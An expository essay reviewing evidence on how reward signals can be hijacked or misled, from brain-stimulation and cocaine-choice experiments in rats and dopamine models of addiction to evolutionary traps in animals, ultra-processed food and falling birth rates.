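The discovery began when James Olds, a psychologist with almost no experience of brain surgery, tried to implant an electrode in a rat's midbrain but put it much too far forward, according to Norgren (2015) in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. He let the rat wander over a table and switched on the current whenever the rat was in a certain corner. The rat kept going back there. When Olds chose a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, an X-ray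 suggested that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, towards the front of the brain, but nobody ever confirmed this.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner then let rats deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever. Some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. Physiologists had stimulated some of the same regions in cats years earlier, but Norgren thinks their training had not prepared them to recognise learning.

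The starving rats come from a later experiment. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let rats press a lever for food during only one hour a day. In that hour, the rats could also press a second lever for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on the second lever that they starved.

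A rat in this position can't put off its meal, because every minute of stimulation leaves it a minute less to eat. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (1964), Valenstein and Beer left the lever available day and night for weeks, and their rats still ate enough to keep up their weight. The starvation therefore required both a short daily feeding time and an electrode.

The site of the electrode probably mattered too. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that wherever stimulation in this region made rats eat, it was also rewarding, and that the rats often stimulated themselves much more when deprived of food. Hunger normally drives an animal to food, but with an electrode here it could also drive the animal back to the lever. Pressing the lever never filled the rat's stomach, so the rat got no bodily signal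 to stop.

### People with electrodes

The best-documented human case is a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues report in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986) that the stimulation gave her erotic sensations and she came to use it compulsively (their description is quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, 2008). At her worst she stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Over two years she became almost completely inactive.

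This comes close to what Russell has in mind, but she did not stimulate herself to death, and at times she begged someone to limit her access to the device, though she always demanded it back soon afterwards. Her case is clearly "hijacking" by Ainslie's test, which reserves the word for temporary preferences, because part of the time she wanted not to use the device.

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients who could stimulate several regions of their own brains, and reports that patients will do so at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. This fits Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, and makes a high rate of self-stimulation poor evidence of pleasure in a person or a rat.

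Portenoy and colleagues concluded that their case establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. One patient is enough to support that conclusion, but not the much stronger claim that anyone would do the same. Doctors write up patients like her because they are unusual. The patients in these reports were also already ill, and their electrodes were in different places. Nobody has given healthy people free access to a well-placed electrode. Russell's prediction could still be right for some electrode, but neither the rats nor the patients show that it holds for people in general.

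### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Drugs are a much more common way to reach the signal. In Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish asked what would happen to a prediction-error learner if a drug raised dopamine directly. Normally, the error falls to zero once the learner's estimate matches the reward. Redish assumed that a drug like cocaine produces a small extra error that no prediction can remove. In simplified form, his formula is

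δ = the larger of (r + γV(new) − V(old) + D) and D

where D is the surge of dopamine that the drug adds.

The second half of the formula keeps the error from ever falling below D, so under Redish's rule each dose adds a little more value, however high the value already is. If the drug only added D to an ordinary error, the value would settle slightly higher, at r + D, and the error would return to zero.

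Suppose a natural reward and a drug are each worth 1, but the drug also adds a D of 0.025, as in one of Redish's simulations. If the learner corrects its estimate by a fifth of each error (a fraction chosen for illustration), the value of the situation that leads to each reward grows as follows.

| Times received | Value for the natural reward | Value for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
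| 100 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 3.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 5.92 |

For the first dozen or so doses there is hardly any difference. After that, the drug's value rises by 0.005 with each dose, without limit. The learner therefore moves from ordinary use to something like compulsion, although its response to the drug has not changed since the first dose.

In Redish's model, the learner can still turn down a drug, depending on how large the alternative is and how much drug it has already had. Redish notes that animals and people take less cocaine when the alternative is more food or more money, and he suggests that this is why treatment programmes that pay people in vouchers to stay off drugs have some success. His model predicts that vouchers should work best early on. It also predicts that users should become less sensitive to price as they gain experience, because the drug's value rises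 while its price stays the same. An older economic theory, "rational addiction", holds that users get as much benefit as they can over time but give too little weight to the distant future. Redish argues that, under this theory, demand for a drug should respond to price about as much as demand for other goods does.

A further prediction is that, after training, cocaine sets off dopamine twice, at the cue and again when the drug arrives, whereas a natural reward sets it off only at the cue. Redish cites some earlier support for this, an experiment by Phillips and colleagues that found both signals in rats.

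Redish thought it highly unlikely that value rises without limit in reality, since the brain compensates for drugs in various ways. In another version of his model, each dose made dopamine 1 per cent less effective. The drug's surges could then add no more than about 0.5 to the value in the example above, however many doses the learner took. But the same change weakens natural rewards, so the drug's value can still exceed theirs. Redish found that this version behaved much like the first.

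### The blocking test

The model's riskiest prediction is that blocking should not occur when the reward is cocaine. In blocking, an animal learns little about a second cue because the first already predicts the reward. Redish reasoned that if cocaine always leaves a prediction error, animals should learn about the second cue just as well as the first.

Panlilio and colleagues tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (2007). Rats first learned that one cue went with cocaine. The researchers then added a second cue and later found that these rats had learned less about it than rats without the earlier training, so blocking occurs with cocaine as it does with food.

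This result is compatible with the experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, in which laser bursts of dopamine did overcome blocking. Those bursts began only when the second cue appeared, so they were better than anything the rats had come to expect. Panlilio's rats got the same drug in both stages, and by the second stage they seem to have learned to expect both the drug and its dopamine surge. An unexpected burst of dopamine can therefore teach an animal something, but that doesn't mean a familiar drug will keep doing so indefinitely.

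The result counts against Redish's floor under the prediction error, but not against the broader idea that drugs distort learning through dopamine. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) keeps much of his model but adds a reward threshold that rises after long use, which allows for blocking. Some evidence links addiction to a blunted signal. A study summarised in Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* found that people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction-error signals than others. The difference was in how their brains registered the reward they received, not the reward they expected. Such a comparison can't show whether cocaine weakened the signal or whether people with a weak signal are more likely to become addicted.

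### Sweet water or cocaine

For decades, most experimenters gave animals a lever for a drug and nothing else worth doing. Pressing the lever in those conditions shows only that the animals prefer the drug to sitting in an empty cage. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats, which were neither hungry nor thirsty, tried each lever twice and then made eight choices between them.

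Ninety-four per cent of the rats preferred saccharin, and the group as a whole preferred it from the second day. They still chose saccharin when the researchers raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. When the rats had to work harder for either reward, their preference for saccharin grew stronger. They preferred cocaine to plain water, so they weren't choosing saccharin just to drink, and they liked ordinary sugar water as much as saccharin.

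Heavy use beforehand made no difference either. Eleven rats could take cocaine for six hours a day for 18 days, and their daily intake more than tripled, from about 7 to 26 milligrams. When offered the choice, none of them came to prefer cocaine. Yet in other experiments that Lenoir and colleagues reviewed, cocaine raised dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sweet drinks did. If animals chose whatever released the most dopamine, these rats should have chosen cocaine.

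Rats will work hard for cocaine, which suggests that they like it. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) raised the number of lever presses needed for each successive reward until the rats gave up. The rats accepted a requirement about twice as high for cocaine as for saccharin-sweetened water. But when the same rats could choose between the two, 24 of the 29 did not prefer cocaine. Part of the explanation is that cocaine is a stimulant and makes rats press levers vigorously. When the researchers left ten minutes between rewards so that this effect could wear off, the rats worked about equally hard for both. In the choice test, the sweet water had to require about eight times as much work as cocaine before the rats found the two equally attractive.

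Cantin and colleagues also reviewed five years of their laboratory's experiments. Even among the rats with the heaviest past use, fewer than 15 per cent went on taking cocaine when they had an alternative. That minority kept choosing cocaine even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar. One group of rats still chose cocaine only 10 per cent of the time after about 1,300 doses each. Redish's model can accommodate this if rats value sweet water very highly, but it doesn't explain why most rats are so willing to stop after so many doses.

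### What a delay does to a drug

Timing explains a good part of the preference for sweet water. A rat tastes saccharin within two seconds of pressing the lever. Lenoir and colleagues knew that cocaine was slower, and saw the first visible reaction about six seconds after an injection, so they delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. The rats still preferred it. But in later measurements, injected cocaine took tens of seconds to reach its full effect on dopamine, so an 18-second delay was probably too short to match it.

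To test this without knowing the exact delay, researchers can postpone both rewards by the same amount. When both arrived a minute later than usual, 13 of 19 rats switched to cocaine.

With the constant discount γ from the standard formula, this could not happen, because an extra minute would shrink both values by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. But Redish notes that people and other animals discount *hyperbolically*, so a reward's value falls steeply with delay at first and more slowly later. Suppose a reward's value is its size divided by one plus its delay in seconds. In this invented example, sweet water has size 1 and no delay, while cocaine has size 2 and a delay of 40 seconds.

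| | Sweet water | Cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 1.000 | 0.049 |
| Sweet water 18 seconds later | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| Both 60 seconds later | 0.016 | 0.020 |

Cocaine is the larger reward in every row, but it is preferred only in the last. On this account, the rats in the earlier experiments chose a small immediate reward over a larger delayed one. The explanation is good but incomplete, since six of the 19 rats did not switch.

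How quickly a drug acts matters in people too. *Neural circuit selective for fast but not slow dopamine increases* cites evidence that people who smoke or inject drugs become addicted more often and more severely than people who swallow or sniff them. An electrode stimulates the brain without the delay of a drug reaching it, which may partly explain why hungry rats gave up food for the stimulation.

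Results from rats may also not apply to primates. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge earlier experiments in which most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to food, even while they lost a dangerous amount of weight. The food in most of those experiments was dry and hardly sweet, and some monkeys had to work ten times as hard for it as for cocaine. But in one study with equal conditions, every monkey chose the highest dose of cocaine over a sugar pellet. Primates may be more susceptible to the drug.

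### Company or methamphetamine

Sweetness is a questionable alternative to test against a drug, because a strong sweetener also exploits a signal that evolved for something else. Lenoir and colleagues call it a *supernormal stimulus*, one that triggers a response more strongly than anything in the environment where the response evolved. The finding that sweetness can compete with a drug would mean more if an ordinary reward could too.

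Venniro and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, let rats press one lever for a drug or another to open a door to a second rat. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), an account by NIDA, the American drug research institute where Venniro worked, reports that the rats opened the door more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. This held for both sexes, for different drugs and doses, and for rats that met criteria modelled on those for human addiction. The preference weakened when the researchers delayed access to the other rat or punished the rat for choosing it.

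Company also affected later drug seeking. Rats that lose access to a drug often seek it more eagerly after some weeks than on the first day. In rats that had simply lost access to methamphetamine, lever presses for the drug in a half-hour test rose between the first day and the fifteenth, from about 25 to 38 in females and from 15 to 35 in males. Rats that had given up the drug for company pressed about 20 times on both days.

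*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* later found that rats will work to switch on the brain cells that company activates, much as Olds's rats worked for current from an electrode. Company and electrical stimulation can apparently act on some of the same brain circuits, so it makes sense that one can compete with the other.

These experiments show that a drug's appeal depends heavily on the alternatives available, which an account based only on the drug's effect on dopamine leaves out. They don't show that drugs are harmless to a rat with companions, or that a lonely person needs only company to recover. Venniro himself stresses that people's social lives are vastly more complicated.

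### How many users become dependent?

Most people who try a drug do not become dependent on it. In *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence* (1994), Anthony, Warner and Kessler used a national survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate what share of people who had tried each drug had ever been dependent on it. The share was 32 per cent for tobacco, 23 per cent for heroin, 17 per cent for cocaine, 15 per cent for alcohol and 9 per cent for cannabis.

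Such estimates depend on the method. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011), used a later survey to estimate the chance that a user would become dependent over a lifetime. Their figures for cocaine (21 per cent) and cannabis (9 per cent) were similar to the earlier ones, and their figure for alcohol (23 per cent) was higher. They estimated 68 per cent for nicotine, so with at least one drug, most users become dependent.

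Cantin and colleagues think their results match the human pattern of a vulnerable minority and a resilient majority. The resemblance is suggestive, but the two figures measure different things. The surveys include people who tried cocaine once, whereas the rats had used it heavily for weeks because the experimenters made it available. People also choose how much to take, so we can't tell from a survey whether those who avoided dependence were resilient or just cautious. In that respect the rat results are better evidence for resilience, though they show it only in rats.

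The ranking is a problem for any theory that a drug's danger depends on the size of its dopamine surge. Nicotine doesn't produce anything like the high of cocaine, yet a larger share of its users become dependent. This is probably partly because smokers get it quickly and many times a day, and because it has long been legal and cheap.

### Gambling on medication

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and drugs called *dopamine agonists* relieve the resulting stiffness and slowness by activating dopamine receptors directly. While taking these drugs, a few patients who had never gambled seriously begin to gamble compulsively, and others compulsively shop, eat or pursue sex.

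Weintraub and colleagues, in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), examined 3,090 patients and found that about 5 per cent had a gambling problem. At least one of the four compulsions affected 17 per cent of those on dopamine agonists and 7 per cent of those who were not. Doctors did not assign the drugs at random, so other differences between the patients may account for some of the gap, but the compulsions often ease when patients take less of the drug.

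The medicine seems to change how these patients learn from other things, though they don't crave the medicine itself. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly, in *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004), found that patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients off it did the reverse. One explanation is that the drug keeps receptors active, which hides the dips in dopamine that normally follow a disappointment.

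Take a bet that wins 1 unit 45 per cent of the time and loses 1 unit otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1. A learner that weighs both kinds of error equally will come to value the bet at −0.1 and leave it alone. If it gives negative errors only half their proper weight, its estimate settles where the two kinds of correction balance:

0.45 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.55 × (1 + V)

which makes V about +0.24. The learner now expects to gain from a bet that loses, and more experience won't correct it. This is a different fault from the one Redish proposed, since here no drug arrives with the reward and the value has a limit. It doesn't explain why most patients on the same drugs never develop the problem.

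### Drugs for appetite and drinking

If drugs of abuse act on systems that evolved for food, a medicine that reduces appetite might also reduce alcohol use. The gut releases the hormone GLP-1 after a meal, and drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide, are now common treatments for diabetes and obesity.

Hendershot and colleagues, in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 adults who had a drinking problem but were not seeking treatment. At the end, those on semaglutide drank less than the placebo group in a laboratory session where alcohol was freely available. In daily life they reported less craving and fewer drinks on days they drank, but they drank on about as many days as the placebo group. In an earlier trial of a related drug, *Exenatide once weekly for alcohol use disorder* (2022), Klausen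 and colleagues found no overall reduction in heavy drinking among 127 patients, although those with obesity did seem to benefit.

Semaglutide may weaken the reward from alcohol, as the theory suggests. But alcohol is high in calories, and semaglutide slows stomach emptying and can cause nausea, so people may drink less for the same reasons that they eat less. A similar effect on a drug without calories, such as nicotine or cocaine, would be better evidence that semaglutide acts on reward in general.

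### Why would a poison be rewarding?

The standard evolutionary explanation of drug use comes from *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective* (1997), by the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and Berridge. They argue that pure drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injection, are new in evolutionary terms. Such drugs bypass the normal systems for judging whether something is useful, and falsely signal a benefit to fitness. Because wanting and liking are separate, a user may keep wanting a drug that no longer brings any pleasure.

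The anthropologists Edward Hagen and Roger Sullivan think this gets the history wrong. In *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (2008), Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein point out that many popular drugs are plant toxins. Tobacco makes nicotine and coca makes cocaine to deter animals from eating their leaves. Plants and the animals that eat them have been evolving against each other for hundreds of millions of years, and our ancestors evolved to taste toxins as bitter, to vomit them up, and to break them down with liver enzymes. On this view, the puzzle is why our brains find any plant toxins rewarding when we have so many defences against them, and why a plant would evolve a chemical that rewards the animals eating it.

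They propose that people evolved to take small, controlled amounts of some toxins because these do more harm to parasites than to the person. Nicotine kills intestinal worms, and farmers have used it to deworm livestock. Among Aka foragers in the Congo basin, Hagen and colleagues found that men with more nicotine in their bodies had fewer worms. But men who smoke more may also differ in other ways that affect their exposure to worms.

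The objection is strong against a careless version of the hijacking account, which assumes that brains evolved without exposure to anything like a drug. It is weaker against Nesse and Berridge, who were concerned with the purity of drugs and the speed of their delivery. Chewing coca leaves gives a person a little cocaine slowly, and the bitter taste limits how much they chew. An injection delivers a large dose at once and bypasses taste, so the defences that Hagen and Sullivan describe cannot work. A plant chemical also need not have evolved to affect people. Insects are the main threat to many plants, and a chemical that disrupts an insect's nerves may happen to raise dopamine in a mammal.

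The two accounts also apply best to different drugs. Yeast produces alcohol in ripe fruit, so alcohol is a poor example of a toxin that animals evolved to avoid. Tobacco best supports Hagen and Sullivan's account, because most people find their first cigarette unpleasant, and a simple false signal of benefit should feel good from the start.

Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of "Pesticides"*, make a prediction that could distinguish the accounts. If the brain treats drugs as toxins, the people with the most to lose from poisoning should avoid them most, so children should rarely use them and women of childbearing age should use them less than men. Both patterns are widespread. But parents and laws also keep drugs from children, and many societies disapprove of women who smoke, so the pattern would probably look much the same even if the brain did not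 treat drugs as toxins.

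## Animals and people in changed surroundings

Even without drugs or electrodes, a reward signal can mislead a healthy brain when the surroundings change. Biologists have found many animals pursuing things that are useless or dangerous to them. Not all of these cases are evidence about reward, because an inborn response to a cue can go wrong in much the same way without any learning.

### Cues that stop working

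The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed that animals sometimes prefer a crude fake to the real thing. Newly hatched herring gulls beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. *On the Stimulus Situation Releasing the Begging Response in the Newly Hatched Herring Gull Chick* (Tinbergen and Perdeck, 1950) reports that chicks pecked about a quarter more often at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen describes oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own.

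Like the strong sweetener in the rat experiments, the rod and the giant egg are *supernormal stimuli*. No wild chick had ever seen a striped rod, so selection had shaped the chicks' preference only through their responses to real bills. The tasty decoy in the earlier example is similar.

A supernormal stimulus can be harmless. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) call the harmful cases *evolutionary traps*. In these, people have suddenly changed the environment so that a cue no longer predicts the good outcome it used to, and animals that still rely on it survive less well or have fewer offspring. If the animal uses the cue to choose where to live, the trap is also an *ecological trap*. In the most severe traps, according to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals prefer the option that is worst for their fitness. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that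 a trapped population can die out if it becomes too small before it adapts.

These definitions cover both fixed responses and learned ones. A bacterium that follows glucose into poison is in a trap, but it has no reward signal that could fail. To show that a reward signal caused the mistake, a researcher would need evidence that the animal repeats the behaviour because of how it turned out last time.

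### Beetles on beer bottles

The best-known trap probably fails that test. Crew's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* describes what two entomologists found near Dongara, Western Australia, in September 1981. Male jewel beetles there fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. The entomologists saw a male trying to mate with a discarded stubby, a short brown beer bottle. Two of the next three bottles also had males on them.

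The entomologists then laid four beer bottles on open ground. Two of them attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the bottles in all, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). Each stayed on until the researchers removed it, including one male whose genitals were being bitten by ants. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggest that the males were attracted by the colour of the glass and the light reflecting off its small bumps, since females are also brown and dimpled. Wine bottles of a different brown attracted none, according to Scientific American.

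The males seem to have responded to colour and texture without needing to learn. A male that learned from results should have given up after a while, because he could not mate with the bottle. Gripping a bumpy brown surface might itself be rewarding to a beetle, but nobody tested this. The observations are also few, and they cover the males' behaviour, not its effect on the population. KUNC adds that brewers removed the bumps to save the beetles and that beetle life then returned to normal, but it cites no source.

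The harm has been measured better in African penguins. When young penguins first leave their colony, they head for cold water rich in plankton, which used to be a reliable sign of fish. Fishing and changes in the ocean have removed most of the fish from some of these areas. Sherley and colleagues (2017), in *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap*, tracked 54 young birds from eight colonies and estimated that the trap roughly halves the number of breeding penguins. This too looks like an inborn response to a cue, since the birds head for this water before they have any experience of the open sea.

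### Learning into a trap and out of it

Learning often fails to rescue animals from traps, and *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) explains why. The animal has to notice the cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and then change its behaviour, and any of these steps can fail. For example, a frog that lays her eggs in a pond usually leaves soon afterwards. If the pond now dries out too early and her tadpoles die, she never finds out, so she cannot learn to choose a deeper one.

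People can sometimes help an animal survive a first mistake that would normally kill it. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, die after attacking the poisonous cane toads that people introduced. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned Taste Aversion Enhances the Survival of an Endangered Predator Imperilled by a Toxic Invader*, fed captive quolls a small dead toad containing a chemical that made them feel sick. After release, these quolls survived longer than untrained ones. Their inborn dislike of nausea could teach them to avoid toads, but a live toad kills a quoll too quickly for it to learn.

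In other cases the animal falls into the trap by learning. Cape gannets, large seabirds of southern Africa, learn to follow fishing boats because the waste thrown overboard is an easy meal, but it is poor food for their chicks. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that the birds are unlikely to stop, because they would have to learn to avoid something that seems rewarding. This failure bears directly on the reward signal, because the meal is rewarding at once and any harm to the chick shows up weeks later.

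However, *A Junk-Food Hypothesis for Gannets Feeding on Fishery Waste* (Grémillet et al., 2008) suggests that gannet parents did distinguish between the waste and their natural prey, which had become scarce. Gannets without chicks did well on the waste. Those with chicks doubled their diving effort in search of better fish, and fed their chicks waste largely because they could not find enough of these. Much of the harm therefore came from a shortage that no reward signal could have corrected.

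### Is the pygmy sloth addicted?

One of Russell's examples is the pygmy three-toed sloth, which lives only on Isla Escudo de Veraguas, a 4.3-square-kilometre island off Panama. He writes that it appears to be addicted to a "Valium-like substance" in the mangrove leaves it eats, and that it may be dying out as a result.

The claim seems to go back to a 2014 study, *Ecology and Neurophysiology of Sleep in Two Wild Sloth Species*, which examined whether predators affect how sloths sleep. Voirin, Scriba and colleagues attached recorders to six pygmy sloths on an island where they have no predators, and to nine sloths of a related species that faces predators on the mainland. Both species slept for a little over nine and a half hours a day, but the island sloths' brain recordings showed weaker slow waves and more of the short bursts called spindles. The island sloths also spent a slightly smaller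 share of their sleep in REM, but this difference was so marginal that the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from it.

Benzodiazepines, the family of drugs that includes Valium, have similar effects on sleep in people. Other researchers had found compounds with benzodiazepine-like effects in a fungus that grows on a different species of mangrove in China. Voirin and colleagues therefore suggested that something in the island sloths' diet might explain their brain waves, but called the idea speculative. They did not analyse the leaves, look for the drug in the sloths, or test whether the sloths prefer leaves that contain it. A claim of addiction would require at least evidence of such a preference. They also noted that the difference could be a harmless genetic accident, which is quite possible in a small island population.

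A popular account by TED reported that Voirin thinks the sloths may visit the mangroves "to get high", but called this a hunch. Russell's version goes further than the measurements support.

The evidence that the species is dying out is also weak. *Observations on the Endemic Pygmy Three-Toed Sloth* (Kaviar, Shockey and Sundberg, 2012) reported a survey of all ten mangrove thickets on the island. The survey found only 79 sloths, according to Scientific American's *Survey of Critically Endangered Pygmy Sloths Finds Just 79 Animals Remain*, which attributed the low number to people cutting down mangroves. At the time, researchers thought that the sloths depended entirely on these trees. Later observers found sloths more than 200 metres inside the forest, and saw them use at least 15 kinds of plant for food and shelter. The latest estimate in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Species Status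 Assessment for the pygmy three-toed sloth* (2023) is 2,000 to 2,500 animals. Surveys of the mangroves between 2014 and 2017 found no decline, although the experts who most recently assessed the species suspect one.

According to the Fish and Wildlife Service, the sloths are threatened by their tiny range, unregulated tourism, tree felling, and people who want them for zoos, pets and photographs. Its assessment doesn't mention a drug in their diet as a threat. In 2013 a Texas aquarium caught 11 of the sloths for export, but protesters stopped the shipment at the airport. In March 2024 the agency proposed listing the species as threatened (*Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants*, 2024).

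The island's age is a further reason for doubt. It separated from the mainland about 9,000 years ago, or roughly 900 to 1,500 sloth generations. If mangrove leaves had been drugging the sloths and seriously reducing their fitness for most of that time, selection should have had time to weaken the attraction, although selection works less reliably in a small population with little genetic variation. The sloth could still be a case of proxy failure, but nobody has yet shown that it consumes the drug, wants it or suffers from it.

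### Caffeine in nectar

Honeybees offer much better evidence that one organism can exploit another's learning. A bee learns to connect a flower's scent with the sugar in its nectar and returns to flowers that smell the same. The nectar of coffee and citrus plants also contains a little caffeine. In *Caffeine in Floral Nectar Enhances a Pollinator's Memory of Reward*, Wright and colleagues (2013) trained bees to connect a scent with sugar, with or without caffeine at concentrations found in nectar. A day later, three times as many bees remembered the scent if their sugar had contained caffeine. Caffeine also made cells in a part of the bee's brain that handles smell and memory respond more strongly.

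Bees dislike the bitter taste of strong caffeine. The nectar contains too little to repel them but enough to affect their memory, as one would expect if the dose had evolved in response to bees' visits.

Remembering a flower better may also benefit the bee if the flower contains sugar. In *Caffeinated Forage Tricks Honeybees into Increasing Foraging and Recruitment Behaviors*, Couvillon and colleagues (2015) tested whether caffeine can also mislead bees. They let bees collect sugar solution from feeders, some of which contained caffeine. Bees that had drunk caffeine came back more often and did more of the dances that direct nestmates to food. The researchers estimated that this quadrupled the number of recruits. The bees also kept returning to the feeder after it was empty. They behaved as though the sugar had been better than it was, so a plant could use caffeine to get the same number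 of visits for less sugar. In the researchers' model, a colony would then store less honey.

The learning system is clearly involved here, because the bees were pursuing a scent or a place that they had learned to value. The sugar does benefit them, but the caffeine inflates the value they learn from it. Whether bees lose much in nature is less clear, because the loss of honey is a model's prediction and depends on how much plants actually cut the sugar in their nectar.

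### Food made to be eaten quickly

People have changed their own surroundings more than any other animal's, and food is the most closely studied example. *Ultra-processed* food is industrial food made largely from refined ingredients and additives that home cooks rarely use. For *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), Hall and colleagues kept 20 adults in a hospital research ward for four weeks. Each adult spent two weeks on ultra-processed meals and two on unprocessed ones, in random order, and could eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals offered on the two diets contained the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

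People ate about 500 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other.

The participants rated both diets as about equally pleasant, so the processed food may not have been a supernormal stimulus. They did eat the processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals was much denser in calories because the researchers had to put much of the fibre into drinks. People may therefore have taken in more before they felt full. Alternatively, people may eat until they have had enough protein, and the processed diet contained slightly less of it, but Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most about half of the difference in intake. The gut's check on sweetness doesn't protect against this kind of overeating, because the food does contain the energy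 that its taste suggests.

Later trials had similar results, though the size of the effect varied. *Ultra-Processed Foods Cause Weight Gain and Increased Energy Intake Associated with Reduced Chewing Frequency* (Hamano and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Japan in which nine overweight men ate each diet for a week. They ate about 810 kilocalories a day more on the processed diet and gained 1.1 kilograms more. *Ultraprocessed or Minimally Processed Diets Following Healthy Dietary Guidelines* (Dicken and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in England that randomised 55 adults and delivered food to their homes for eight weeks per diet. Both diets followed national nutrition guidelines, and people lost weight on both, about 1 per cent of their body weight on the processed diet and 2 per cent on the minimally processed one. So processing matters even in an otherwise healthy diet, but it does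 not always make people gain weight.

None of these trials measured reward in the brain, but other experiments have, with mixed results. *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward* (DiFeliceantonio and colleagues, 2018) found that people would pay more for snacks containing both fat and carbohydrate than for equally familiar snacks with the same calories from only one of them. Few natural foods combine the two in large amounts. *Habitual Daily Intake of a Sweet and Fatty Snack Modulates Reward Processing in Humans* (Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues, 2023) described a trial in which people ate a small yoghurt twice a day for eight weeks. Those whose yoghurt was rich in fat and sugar came to like low-fat food less, even though they had not gained more weight than the others, which is good evidence of learning. However, *Brain Dopamine Responses to Ultra-Processed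 Milkshakes Are Highly Variable* (Darcey and colleagues, 2025) reported no significant average rise in dopamine in 50 adults scanned after drinking a sweet, fatty milkshake. That counts against the popular claim that such food acts on the brain like cocaine.

Overeating also doesn't necessarily reduce fitness. Severe obesity makes it harder to have children, but much of the harm from a poor diet comes after people have finished having them, when selection is weak. Cheap calories have also saved many people from starving. The trials show that appetite can be a poor guide to how much to eat when food is soft, dense and plentiful, but they can't show how much this affects how many descendants people have.

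### Contraception and falling birth rates

Contraception directly affects that number. People inherit a desire for sex and, in most cases, a tendency to become attached to babies. As long as sex regularly led to pregnancy, these were enough to produce children, whether or not anyone wanted a particular number. Contraception lets people have the reward of sex without its main benefit to fitness, and unlike the beetles, they do this knowingly.

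According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from about five in the early 1960s. In more than half of all countries, the average is below 2.1, the level that keeps a population stable in the long run. South Korea's average was 0.72 in 2023.

Contraceptives make small families easier but can't be the whole cause. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, when couples had to rely mainly on withdrawal and abstinence. People evidently had other reasons to want fewer children, some of which may also be proxies for fitness. In *Men's Status and Reproductive Success in 33 Nonindustrial Societies* (2016), von Rueden and Jaeggi found that men of higher status tended to have more children, though the link was modest. In such societies, a desire for status would have helped to spread genes. Where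 status requires long education and a career, the same desire can lead people to delay having children until they have time for only one or two.

The fall in births per woman is smaller if one counts only children who grow up. In past societies nearly half of all children died before adulthood, so a woman who gave birth to five would have raised about 2.5. Today about 96 per cent of children live to the age of five, so 2.3 births leave about 2.2 survivors. The world average has hardly changed by this measure, but South Korea's is far lower.

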